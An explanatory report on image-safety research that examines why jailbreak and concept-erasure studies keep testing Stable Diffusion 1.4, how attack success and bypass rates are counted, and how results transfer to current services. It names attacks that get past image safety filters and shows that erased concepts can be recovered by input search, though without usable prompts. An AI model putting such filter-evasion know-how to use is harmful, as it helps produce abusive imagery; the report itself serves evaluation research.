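# Stale targets in image-safety benchmarks: why attacks are still tested on outdated open models, and what the results mean

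## What does a robustness claim about an image model consist of?

A text-to-image model is a program that produces an image from a written description, called a prompt. Developers add safeguards to prevent it from producing certain images, such as gore, hate propaganda or sexual pictures of real people, and researchers test whether these safeguards work. In a typical test, researchers take a fixed list of harmful requests, reword each one with an attack method, send the reworded requests to a model and count how often it produces an unsafe image. The percentage they report supports a robustness claim, which is a statement about how well a system resists misuse.

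Attack success rates vary widely between systems. In *PIXJAIL*, Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran eleven published attack methods against Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, and GPT-image-2, which OpenAI introduced in ChatGPT in April 2026. The methods succeeded on between 49.7% and 94.5% of the test prompts on the older model, while the best of them reached 3.9% on GPT-image-2. Both results can be correct, but to judge what either one implies about image generators in general, a reader needs to know roughly how the systems work and exactly what the researchers counted.

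### From prompt to image

Most published attacks and safeguards concern Stable Diffusion. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) divides the model into three parts. A text encoder called CLIP converts the prompt into numbers. A denoising network, of a type called a U-Net, starts from random noise and removes a little of it at a time, guided by those numbers. A decoder then turns the result into pixels. The denoising is done on a compressed version of the image, which keeps the computation small enough for a home graphics card.

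The denoising network learns from captioned pictures. The developers add a known amount of noise to a picture and adjust the network until it can predict that noise from the noisy picture and the caption. When someone later requests an image, the network makes two predictions at every step, one with the prompt and one without, and the program exaggerates the difference:

noise to remove = prediction without prompt + α × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

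When α is above 1, the image follows the prompt more closely. The calculation doesn't distinguish acceptable images from unacceptable ones, and a prompt can produce any kind of content that was in the training images. The training images for the first Stable Diffusion models included adult material. In the model card for version 1.3 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, the developers warn that the training data is not fit for product use without additional safety mechanisms. Version 1.4 is the same model after a little more training.

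Safeguards can act at several points. A prompt filter checks the request before generation and blocks it if it looks unsafe. An image filter checks the finished picture. According to the model card that the hosting company DeepInfra reproduces, the image filter supplied with Stable Diffusion 1.4 compares each picture with a fixed, hidden list of unsuitable concepts, using a weight that the developers set by hand for each concept. Concept erasure works inside the model. Some erasure methods alter the model's parameters so that a word such as "nudity" no longer leads to a nude; others leave the parameters alone and add a term to the noise calculation that steers the image away from the concept. When a filter blocks something, the user gets a refusal or a blank, whereas a model with an erased concept returns a picture of something else.

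How much these safeguards restrain a user depends on who runs the model. Stable Diffusion 1.4 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters, run them and alter them. Willison (August 2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that the crucial difference from OpenAI's DALL-E was that "they released the whole thing". Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* lists the image filter as part of the default package and adds that the filter's parameters "can be readily adjusted". A person who runs the model at home can also remove the filter.

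A deployed system is the whole service a user interacts with, and the model is one component of it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes the layers around GPT-image-2. Classifiers block some requests before they reach the image model. A second model, trained to reason about OpenAI's content policies, checks the user's text and any pictures they supply, then checks the output before the user sees it. OpenAI also suspends some accounts that show a pattern of biological misuse. Users cannot switch off these safeguards, and researchers cannot inspect them. When a request to GPT-image-2 fails, Sheng and colleagues therefore have to infer the cause from the service's outward behaviour.

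Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announces a model that anyone can download and fine-tune, and that the company also hosts as a paid service. The hosted version adds "prompt upsampling", which automatically elaborates the user's prompt. A test of the downloaded files and a test of the service would both carry the name FLUX 3 Image Klein, but the image generator would receive different text in each.

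### The models from 2022 to 2026

Stable Diffusion 1.4 came out on 22 August 2022. Black Forest Labs, the developer of FLUX, launched two years later with a team that had worked on Stable Diffusion (Move the Needle, *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation*, 2026). Both FLUX and OpenAI's image models have developed quickly in 2026. The dates for this year come from Black Forest Labs' announcements *FLUX 3* (2026) and *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), and from OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) and *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

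| Model | Date | Weights | What matters for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 22 August 2022 | open | CLIP text encoder; U-Net; adult material in the training data |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | October 2022 | open | same design, longer training |
| SDXL 1.0 | 26 July 2023 | open | two text encoders; larger U-Net |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | first half of 2024 | open (Medium version) | three text encoders; transformer in place of the U-Net; a filter on explicit training images |
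| FLUX.1 | August 2024 | open for some versions | two text encoders; transformer |
| GPT-image-2 (ChatGPT Images 2.0) | 21 April 2026 | closed | several layers of safeguards around the model |
| FLUX 3 | 23 July 2026 | open for the small Klein version, from 15 October | joint training on images, video and audio |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 8 September 2026 | closed | safety classifiers applied to the training data |
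| GPT-Image-2.6 | 4 November 2026 | closed | faster generation; animated images |
| FLUX 3.1 Image | 3 December 2026 | under licence to companies | faster generation and editing |

Three of these changes directly affect safety tests. The first is the text encoder. CLIP was trained on image captions, while Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 add T5, a language model that was trained on continuous text and handles long sentences better. An odd string of words that CLIP places close to a forbidden concept may have no particular meaning in T5's encoding.

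The denoising network has also changed, from a U-Net to a transformer. A U-Net shrinks the image representation in stages and then expands it again, whereas a transformer treats the image as a sequence of patches and relates every patch to every other. This matters most for concept erasure, because a method that edits particular U-Net layers needs adapting for a model without those layers.

A low attack score may also reflect a model's training data more than any safeguard, because a model trained on few explicit pictures is bad at producing them, whatever the prompt. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports that OpenAI used safety classifiers to prevent or reduce harmful and explicit content in the training data. The published figures don't show how much of the service's resistance comes from this step, because OpenAI tests the model and the later safeguards but not a version trained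 on unfiltered data.

### Two ways of counting

Take a list of N harmful requests. For request number i, let z<sub>i</sub> equal 1 if the system does not block the image and a judge finds that the image meets the harmful request. In every other case z<sub>i</sub> equals 0. The attack success rate is the mean:

attack success rate = (z<sub>1</sub> + z<sub>2</sub> + … + z<sub>N</sub>) / N

The judge is the classifier, larger AI model or person that decides whether an output counts as unsafe. In Sheng and colleagues' version, the judge scores each image, and an image counts as unsafe if its score reaches a threshold. The judge compares the image with both the original request and the attacker's rewording. This matters because a rewording can drift so far from the request that the model follows it faithfully and produces a harmless image.

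The bypass rate is the share of items that a filter fails to block, whether or not the picture shows what the request asked for. An image has to get past the filter to count as a success, so the attack success rate can never exceed the bypass rate in the same run, but it can be far lower. For example, if concept erasure works perfectly and the model answers every request for a nude with a picture of a coat, an image filter will let every picture through, giving a bypass rate of 100% and an attack success rate of zero.

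Papers have reported both bypass rate and attack success, and the headline numbers look alike. SneakyPrompt and JailFuzzer each have a published bypass rate of 100% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which Sheng and colleagues reproduced exactly in their comparison of attacks. When they ran all the attacks through one common procedure and measured attack success, these two scored 53.0% and 50.3% on the same model. The change of measure may not explain the whole drop, because the common procedure also replaced each paper's own choice of prompts, filter and judge.

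Some studies use an intermediate measure, counting an image if it passes the filter and its CLIP similarity to the prompt is high enough. Sheng and colleagues set the threshold at 0.26. This excludes images unrelated to the prompt, but it does not establish that the rest are harmful.

### Five parts of a claim

A measured rate applies to a particular combination of target model, prompt set, filter, judge and number of attempts. An invented example shows how much each part can affect the rate. A team sends 100 harmful prompts, once each, to an old open-weight model with an image filter. The filter blocks 30 of the images. Of the 70 that pass, the judge finds that 50 show what the prompt asked for. The team then runs five variations, each with only one part changed.

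| Change from the first test | Bypass rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 50% |
| Target: a model that saw almost no explicit images in training | 92% | 12% |
| Prompts: 100 requests on other subjects, such as political deception | 85% | 35% |
| Filter: a prompt filter added in front of the image filter | 40% | 24% |
| Judge: a higher threshold for calling an image unsafe | 70% | 31% |
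| Attempts: four per prompt, of which one has to succeed | 88% | 72% |

With the new target, the two rates move in opposite directions. The model now produces mostly harmless pictures, so the image filter has less to block and the bypass rate rises, even though the system is much harder to misuse. Someone who read only the bypass rate would conclude that the system had become easier to misuse.

If every attempt on every prompt had the same independent chance p of success, the success rate after K attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)<sup>K</sup>. With p at one half and four attempts, that is 94%. The rate in the last row's example is 72% because some prompts work nearly every time and others hardly ever, and repetition does little for either kind. Converting a one-attempt figure into a four-attempt figure therefore requires the results for individual prompts.

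OpenAI's published test results for ChatGPT Images 2.0 show how filters change the violation rate. OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts it had designed to produce violations. An AI grader, using the consensus of ten gradings per image, found 685 violations, or 22.0%. The image check caught 598 of those, which would leave 87, or 2.8% of all the images. The prompt check caught another 60, leaving 27, or about 0.9%. A paper could truthfully report 22% or 0.9% for the same model on the same prompts, depending on whether it meant the model alone or the service with its checks.

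The same test also covered a "thinking" mode, in which the model is trained to turn harmful requests into safe pictures. Before filtering, the grader found violations in 6.7% of 6,944 images, under a third of the rate in the ordinary mode. After filtering, the rate was 0.8%. The violation rates of the two modes therefore differ greatly when the model is measured alone but are nearly the same once the service's filters are applied, at least on these prompts. OpenAI ran some of the prompts more than once in thinking mode to collect enough violations.

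The choice of prompts matters just as much. In the later test that OpenAI published with Images 2.5, the safeguards around Images 2.0 blocked 87.6% of the prompts about sexual content but only 9.6% of the political ones. The model's output for the political prompts was mostly acceptable and didn't need blocking. An overall score for such a service depends heavily on the mix of prompts.

In that later test, 1.64% of prompts to Images 2.0 overall led to an unsafe image that a user would have seen. The April results work out to 0.9%. OpenAI does not explain the difference, and the prompts, the grading or the safeguards may have changed in between. OpenAI says its numbers apply only to a fixed test set and the configurations it evaluated.

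Sheng and colleagues reported a larger discrepancy with the target held constant. They ran an attack named DACA on Stable Diffusion 1.4. It succeeded 28.3% of the time under the conditions of the paper that introduced it, and 94.5% of the time with the prompts, filter and judge that Sheng and colleagues applied to every method. So "DACA works on Stable Diffusion 1.4" means little unless the prompts, filter and judge are also specified.

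Even a complete list of the five parts can be too little to reproduce a result. The team had no code for another method, R2A, so they rebuilt the test from the paper's text and got 73.9%, where the paper reports 90%. They attribute gaps of this kind to details such as random seeds, the settings of the denoising process, the version of the safety filter and the judge's threshold. These all belong to the target, the filter or the judge, which is a reason to specify each part exactly and not just by name.

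### When a target is stale

A target model is stale when it differs so much from the systems a claim is about that results from testing it no longer support the claim. Staleness therefore depends on both the target and the claim, and age alone does not make a target stale.

Suppose a study finds that a concept-erasure method fails on Stable Diffusion 1.4. That model is the right target for the claim that the method fails on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and it still will be in ten years. It is also a fair target for a claim about people who run the model on their own computers, since its weights remain in circulation and the developer can't update the copies. But the experiment provides very little evidence that image services in late 2026 are easy to misuse, because those services run other models behind other filters. Supporting that claim would require separate evidence of transfer, that is, evidence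 that a result on one model holds on another.

New models can be stale targets too. GPT-image-2 was current when Sheng and colleagues tested it in the first half of 2026, but by November OpenAI had released two successors. Their result is still good evidence about the service as it stood in the spring, but it applies to the service in December only to the extent that the model and its safeguards have stayed similar. OpenAI describes the safeguards for Images 2.5 as built on the same foundations, with additions. If a service runs the downloadable FLUX 3 Image Klein behind strict filters, a test of the downloadable model from October 2026 could be a worse guide to that service than an older test of the complete service.

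Anyone who calls a target stale therefore has to name the system that the claim is about and identify a difference between the two, such as in the encoder, the training data or the filters, that would plausibly change the result.

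## How old are the models and prompt sets that current papers use?

In 2026, Stable Diffusion 1.4 was still a standard model for comparing attacks and safeguards, often with prompts from 2022 or 2023. Nobody seems to have published a full count of the papers that test on old models, but the partial counts consistently show that the practice is widespread.

### Attack papers

The eleven attack methods that Sheng and colleagues compared in June 2026 come from papers dated May 2023 to April 2026. For each method, they also reproduced the original test using that paper's model and prompt set.

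| Paper dated | Method | Target in the reproduction | Prompt set |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | SneakyPrompt | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | NSFW-200 |
| November 2023 | MMA-Diffusion | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | MMA |
| December 2023 | DACA | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | VBCDE |
| March 2024 | Ring-A-Bell | Safe Latent Diffusion | I2P |
| April 2024 | JPA | Safe Latent Diffusion | I2P |
| August 2024 | JailFuzzer | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | NSFW-200 |
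| December 2024 | HTS | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | LAION-COCO |
| February 2025 | DiffZOO | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | I2P |
| February 2025 | PGJ | SDXL | NSFW-200 |
| March 2025 | R2A | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | I2P |
| April 2026 | Low-Effort | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | I2P |

Six of the eleven reproductions ran on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and two on the closely related 1.5. Two ran on Safe Latent Diffusion, which is Stable Diffusion with a safeguard that steers images away from unsafe content. The newest target is SDXL, from July 2023. The prompt sets are about as old. I2P, used in five of the reproductions, comes from the paper that introduced Safe Latent Diffusion, and NSFW-200, used in three, comes from the SneakyPrompt paper.

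Stable Diffusion 1.4 was a natural choice for early papers. It was nine months old when the SneakyPrompt paper appeared, and SDXL did not exist yet. It was 31 months old when the R2A paper appeared, and Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 were already available to download. The target listed for Low-Effort was three and a half years old when that paper appeared.

The table gives only the setting that Sheng and colleagues chose to reproduce from each paper, and some papers tested more. Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, also ran their attack on Gemini, Qwen 2 and Sora, but used Stable Diffusion to compare it with earlier attacks, "for fair comparison". (They give the version as 1.4, while the reproduction gives 1.5.) A reproduction study is also bound to favour models that people can still run, and a closed service from 2023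 may no longer be available. The table therefore makes the testing look narrower than it was, but it is a fair guide to the models researchers use to compare attacks.

A more recent attack paper, *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks* (September 2026), has a similar mixture. It covers Stable Diffusion 1.4, SDXL, DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, and two of its three prompt sets are NSFW-200 and I2P.

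### Safeguard papers

Research on safeguards, especially concept erasure, relies on the old model at least as heavily. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, call Stable Diffusion 1.4 "the most widely used backbone in prior concept-erasure studies" and run their main experiments on it. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the unedited 1.4 as the reference point in its results. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026), which appeared in October, tests its safeguard on 1.4 against prompts for nudity and several other kinds of unsafe content. *Keep It CALM* (2026), from the same month, also mainly uses 1.4, "following common settings in prior works".

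Many of these papers also test a newer model, but that model can still be old. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, then a further test on 2.1, and concludes that the method generalises to "newer diffusion model variants". Version 2.1 came out in December 2022, more than three years before the paper.

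When the second model is recent, there tends to be less evidence on it. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained its safeguard on prompts written by GPT-5.3 Instant, a language model from 2026. It then compared the safeguard with ten earlier methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, but with only two on Stable Diffusion 3.5, from 2024, because most of the methods that require training did not apply to the newer design. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues compared their safeguard with four methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and one on FLUX. *Keep It CALM* describes its tests on SDXL, FLUX.1 and two other models as a preliminary study.

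*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) came closer to an even comparison between older and newer models. It compares a new method with 15 earlier ones on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 11 on Stable Diffusion 3, with further tests on Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and FLUX.1. The paper shows that such a comparison is possible, although four of the methods tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4 were not tested on Stable Diffusion 3.

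New benchmarks also use the old model. *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) compares 13 erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. *M-ErasureBench* (December 2025) tests learned embeddings and inverted images as well as written prompts, but its base model is also 1.4. Researchers who want to add a new method to either ranking have to run it on this model, which dates from 2022.

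### Papers that use newer targets

Some groups have moved from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to newer models. *Differential Vector Erasure* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents an erasure method for FLUX.1 and adapts the older methods to that model for comparison, but it still uses prompts from I2P.

*Reading Between the Pixels* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests seven recent models: GPT Image 1 and 1.5, two of Google's Banana models, Seedream 4.5, HunyuanImage-3.0 and Qwen-Image. The paper studies harmful text inside images. Earlier image models often rendered text illegibly, so Stable Diffusion 1.4 would have been a poor target for this study even when it was new.

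Studies that compare models rather than propose a method also tend to use recent ones. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compares two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with five multimodal language models that can generate images. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026) covers ten models, some with U-Nets and some with transformers. The open targets in *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) include Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) covers eight open models of different generations, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to Stable Diffusion 3 and HiDream.

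### Two small counts

A proper estimate would need a survey of the models that image-safety papers target, and none seems to exist. *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* (2025) is the closest, but it covers datasets rather than target models. Two smaller counts roughly indicate the proportions.

The better of them comes from a table in which Li and colleagues list 22 earlier erasure methods and mark the model families that each one covers. A method gets a mark for a family if its original paper tested it there, or if its official code supports that family. Adding up the marks gives:

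| Model family | Methods covering it, of 22 |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 19 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 8 |
| SDXL | 5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 1 |
| FLUX | 5 |

Thirteen of the 22 methods cover nothing later than Stable Diffusion 2 (2022). Only six cover either of the transformer models, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. Li and colleagues had some incentive to show that earlier coverage was narrow, since theirs is the only method in the table with a mark in every column. But they gave marks generously. An erasure method called ESD gets one for FLUX, although Zhang, Cheng and colleagues left it out of their own FLUX tests as incompatible. The 22 methods also go back several years, so the table is a better guide to existing methods overall than to what researchers do in 2026.

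A rougher count covers only 2026. Keyword searches found fourteen papers from that year with new safety experiments on text-to-image models, a criterion that excludes the reproductions by Sheng and colleagues.

| Targets | Papers from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 for the main experiments | *Decoupled Safety Control*; *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and at least one later model | *Keep It CALM*; *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks*; *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*; Mustafa and colleagues; Li and colleagues; Zhang, Cheng and colleagues; Farashah and colleagues |
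| Newer models, or a panel of many | *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*; *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*; *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*; Zhang, Zhong and colleagues; Ying and colleagues |

At least nine of the fourteen papers tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Some of the searches included that model's name, so the share in the whole literature is probably lower, and fourteen papers are too few to estimate it. Papers were still testing on the model in the autumn of 2026, but using it alone seems to have become less common than using it alongside a later model.

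### Audits of language-model research

Research on language models has much larger counts. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, searched a database of academic publications for papers dated between January 2022 and April 2026. They found 18,574 that tested a language model on an applied task, most often in medicine. To measure how far each paper was behind, they used an index from the research group Epoch AI that merges many benchmarks into one capability score:

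gap = score of the best model available on the test date − score of the best model in the paper

The median gap was 10.45 points among the 12,668 papers with enough information to calculate it, and the gap was growing by 4.07 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

These figures depend heavily on estimated dates. Of the 4,757 papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could analyse, 18.4% state when the tests took place. For most of the others, the audit assumes the tests took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that state a date and whose model has a score, the median gap is 3.52 points, about a third of the headline figure.

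The difference has two plausible explanations. First, the 180-day rule may inflate the gap. If a paper spent a year in review, the rule dates its experiment about six months too late, so the comparison model may not have existed at the time. Second, researchers who record their test dates may be more careful in general and pick better models. The published figures do not separate these explanations. Gringras and Salahshoor report that the median stays above zero without any estimated dates, so the existence of a lag is much better established than its size.

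Vague model names are another problem. According to the audit, the best model in 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025 was GPT-3.5 or earlier, but only 174 of those papers name GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others refer only to "ChatGPT", which has run on a succession of models. The audit's main analysis treats an unspecified ChatGPT as GPT-3.5. Using labels that take the date into account reduces the overall median gap to 9.01.

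Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, measured age in days instead. In 40 publications that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026, the newest model in each was a median of 281 days old at publication. In 35 of the 40, at least one of the tested model families already had a public successor. Seven gave a version precise enough to identify the tested model, and three repeated some of their tests on a successor.

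Iacono picked the 40 publications by hand to cover a wide range of tasks, and he coded them without a second reviewer. He says they cannot show how common anything is across the field, but they do provide detailed examples. In three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026, the newest models were between 455 and 722 days old, so a recent paper does not necessarily use a recent model.

### What carries over to image research

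Neither audit set out to sample image-safety research, and Gringras and Salahshoor's index scores language models, so these results can't be used to estimate the gap for image papers. Both audits also rate a paper by the best or newest model in it, which would hide much of the testing on outdated models. By that standard, *Keep It CALM* is a paper about FLUX.1 and other recent models, although most of its evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4. A census of image-safety papers would have to record the model behind the main result as well as the newest model tested.

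The finding about missing dates and versions applies only to image papers that test hosted services. *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks* lists "Midjourney" among its targets with no version number, which is as ambiguous as "ChatGPT". A result on Stable Diffusion 1.4 can be understood without a test date because the model's parameters don't change. In this one respect, the papers with the oldest targets are easier to interpret than those that test live products.

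Testing a weak language model usually makes AI look less capable than it is, but testing an old image model can make newer ones look either more or less safe than they are, depending on the comparison. In tests by Sheng and colleagues, attacks succeeded far more often on Stable Diffusion 1.4 than on GPT-image-2, so results from 1.4 make a current service look easier to misuse than it is. But among the eight open models in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, 1.4 was one of the two that produced the least risky content. The paper attributes this to more capable models following instructions better, including harmful ones. Because the error can go either way, no standard adjustment for a model's age could correct it.

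Iacono's figures help show whether slow publication explains the old targets. In his sample, the newest model tested in a paper was a median of 395 days old for journal articles and 56 days old for preprints, and the longest lag was 939 days. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was about 1,500 days old when *Decoupled Safety Control* appeared in October 2026, and FLUX.1 had been available to download for more than two years. Peer review is very unlikely to cause a delay that long, so researchers are choosing the old model deliberately.

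## Why do researchers test on old open models, and when are they right to?

Most of researchers' reasons for testing on Stable Diffusion 1.4 apply to any open-weight model, and only a few are reasons to choose one from 2022. FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 also have downloadable weights, so the general reasons don't explain why so many papers use 1.4.

### Comparison with earlier methods

In their papers, researchers tend to say that they test on old models so that their results can be compared with earlier work. A team with a new attack or safeguard has to show that it improves on published ones, and most of those have results on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Mustafa and colleagues, for example, said they used it to compare their attack fairly with six earlier ones. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues reused both the model and the test items from earlier erasure papers. The items are ten categories from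 ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and they include cassette players, chain saws and the tench, a freshwater fish.

Once researchers compare methods in this way, the old model becomes hard to leave:

1. In 2023, a team publishes an erasure method and tests it on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is still in wide use. The team's code works with that model.
2. A second team has a better method and needs to run the first one beside it. The cheapest place to do so is the model that the first team's code already supports.
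3. After a few rounds, a new paper has to beat five methods. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, its authors can run five existing programs. On a newer model they would first have to adapt all five, then convince reviewers that they had adapted their rivals' methods properly.
4. Some methods can't be adapted, so the comparison on the newer model has fewer entries. The fuller comparison on the old model becomes the main result.
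5. The new paper's code and best-known numbers are now tied to Stable Diffusion 1.4 too, and the next team has six methods to beat.

Every team here acts sensibly, but the cost of moving to another model rises with each paper.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues ran into the fourth step when they extended their tests to FLUX. ESD, one of their four rival methods, changes the noise that a model predicts. FLUX instead predicts the direction in which the image should move at each step, so ESD has no noise prediction to change. The team found no direct support for two other methods, which rely on pruning and on adversarial training. That left only UCE, which edits the model with a single calculation.

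Results on a shared target are also less comparable than they seem. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues had to rerun every method instead of copying results from earlier papers, because they had changed the scoring. They counted only the classifier's first guess about what a picture showed, where an earlier study had accepted any of the top five, and they treated "tape player" as a correct answer for "cassette player".

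*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that such reruns are also common in research on language models. Papers often use their own subset of a prompt set, so later teams have to repeat earlier experiments on a new subset. Small technical choices also affect results. When Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one model under several reasonable configurations, its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%.

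If a team has to rerun everything anyway, using an old model mainly saves the work of adapting code. One team could do that work for everyone. Li and colleagues have already run eleven earlier erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 3. But somebody then has to maintain the shared code, and Beyer and colleagues argue that academic institutions give too little credit for maintenance to justify the effort.

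### Questions that need the weights

Some questions about safeguards require access to the model itself, for example to erase a concept or inspect a half-finished image. Researchers can do this with an open model, but a closed service only lets them send prompts and look at the pictures.

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) asked whether erasure removes a model's knowledge of a concept or only stops the usual words from producing it. They describe two possible mechanisms. In guidance-based avoidance, the model could still draw a church, for example, but the word "church" now guides it toward other images. In destruction-based removal, the model has become unlikely to draw a church by any method.

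They used seven erasure methods to remove ten kinds of object and three artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then looked for traces of each concept with several independent tests. One test, Textual Inversion, searches for an input that brings the concept back. The table gives the share of images in which a classifier recognised the concept. A low figure in the first two columns of results means thorough erasure, while a high figure in the last column means the model can still draw other things.

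| Erasure method | Erased concept, ordinary prompt | Erased concept, Textual Inversion | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

All seven methods look successful with ordinary prompts, but only three withstand a search for a better input, and those three do the most damage to unrelated concepts.

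In another test, the edited model finished images that the unedited model had begun. When the unedited model had done 10 of the 50 steps, the classifier recognised the concept in 62.1% of UCE's images, 21.2% of STEREO's and 3.2% of those from gradient ascent. STEREO had almost completely resisted Textual Inversion, so that test alone would have made its erasure look more thorough than it was. Lu and colleagues accept that the division between avoidance and removal isn't absolute, partly because of results like this.

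The model's age doesn't weaken the central finding. Any downloadable model would have worked, since one is enough to prove that a concept can survive an erasure that looks complete. A broader claim, such as that UCE always hides concepts instead of removing them, would need tests on other model designs. Lu and colleagues also covered only objects and styles and excluded abstract ideas such as violence, so their percentages don't estimate how often a model with safeguards would produce harmful pictures.

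This study couldn't use GPT-image-2 because it needed access to the model's weights, but it could have used Stable Diffusion 3.5. It probably used the older model because the existing erasure code supported it.

### Services that change or disappear

Experiments on closed services can be impossible to repeat. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that companies often update closed models without announcing it. Researchers may therefore not know which version they tested.

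Companies also withdraw models altogether. The dates below come from two versions of OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, one from the summer of 2026 and one from mid-November, and from Google's change log for its Gemini API, the interface through which programs use its models.

| Model | Company gave notice | Shutdown date | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 | 14 November 2025 | 12 May 2026 | 179 days |
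| GPT-image-1 | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 184 days |
| GPT-image-1.5 | 2 June 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 182 days |
| Imagen 4 (Google) | 15 June 2026 | 17 August 2026 | 63 days |
| GPT-image-2 | 10 November 2026 | 10 February 2027 | 92 days |

OpenAI will shut down GPT-image-2 in February, when it will have been available for less than ten months. Researchers have until then to check the comparison by Sheng and colleagues, in which attacks hardly ever succeeded on this model. *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks* reported results on DALL-E 3 in September 2026, four months after OpenAI removed that model from its API. OpenAI offers some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown date, but they have to arrange it with the sales team.

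The notice periods are also getting shorter. In the summer, OpenAI promised at least six months' notice for generally available models and had no separate rule for image generators. By mid-November it had put image generators in a group that gets at least three months' notice, and peer review can easily take longer than that.

Researchers can easily tell when a model has been withdrawn, because requests to it fail, but redirection to another model is harder to detect. On 8 October 2026, Google retired the text model Gemini 3.7 Flash, released on 13 August, and began sending requests for it to its successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash. A researcher who reran an old test script after that date would get answers from the new model under the old name. Google's log lists no such redirection for its image models, but the same thing could happen in a test of an image service.

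Moving a test to the recommended replacement can change more than the model. Firebase's *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* describes this switch for app developers who have to make it. Imagen had a setting for whether it could generate pictures of people, but the replacement models don't support it and allow such pictures by default. Developers also have to rewrite their safety settings in a different form. A change in the attack success rate after the switch could therefore come from the settings.

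These problems are a strong argument for including at least one open-weight model in a study, but it need not be an old one. Anyone with a copy of FLUX.1 can repeat an old experiment on it, just as they can with Stable Diffusion 1.4. A test of a service is still evidence about that service on that date, even if nobody can repeat it. If researchers save the prompts, images, settings and dates, others can at least check the scoring.

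### Cost

Cost is a reason to test on old models as well as open ones, since later models have tended to be larger. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues' erasure method for Stable Diffusion 1.4 took a few seconds on an Nvidia 3090, a consumer graphics card, while the slower methods in their comparison took minutes or hours. Lu and colleagues did all their training and testing on two A6000 workstation cards. A university group can afford this equipment.

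The computing power an experiment needs depends on the number of runs as well as the size of each one. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tested several erasure methods on many concepts, generating ten images for every prompt. Attacks can need far more computing power. Beyer and colleagues note that GCG, a well-known attack on language models, by default needs 256,000 forward passes through the target model for a single prompt. They say limited computing power is one reason papers test on as few as 40 or 50 prompts.

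A small test on a current system can still be enough if an attack's success rate there is very different from its rate on the old model. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes in 150 attempts give a 95% confidence interval from 41.7% to 58.3%, which is too wide to rank two similar attacks. By the same formula, 6 successes in 150 attempts would give an interval from roughly 1% to 9%. So 150 prompts would easily be enough to detect a drop from 50% success on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 4% on a current service. Sheng and colleagues found a gap about that large between the old model and GPT-image-2.

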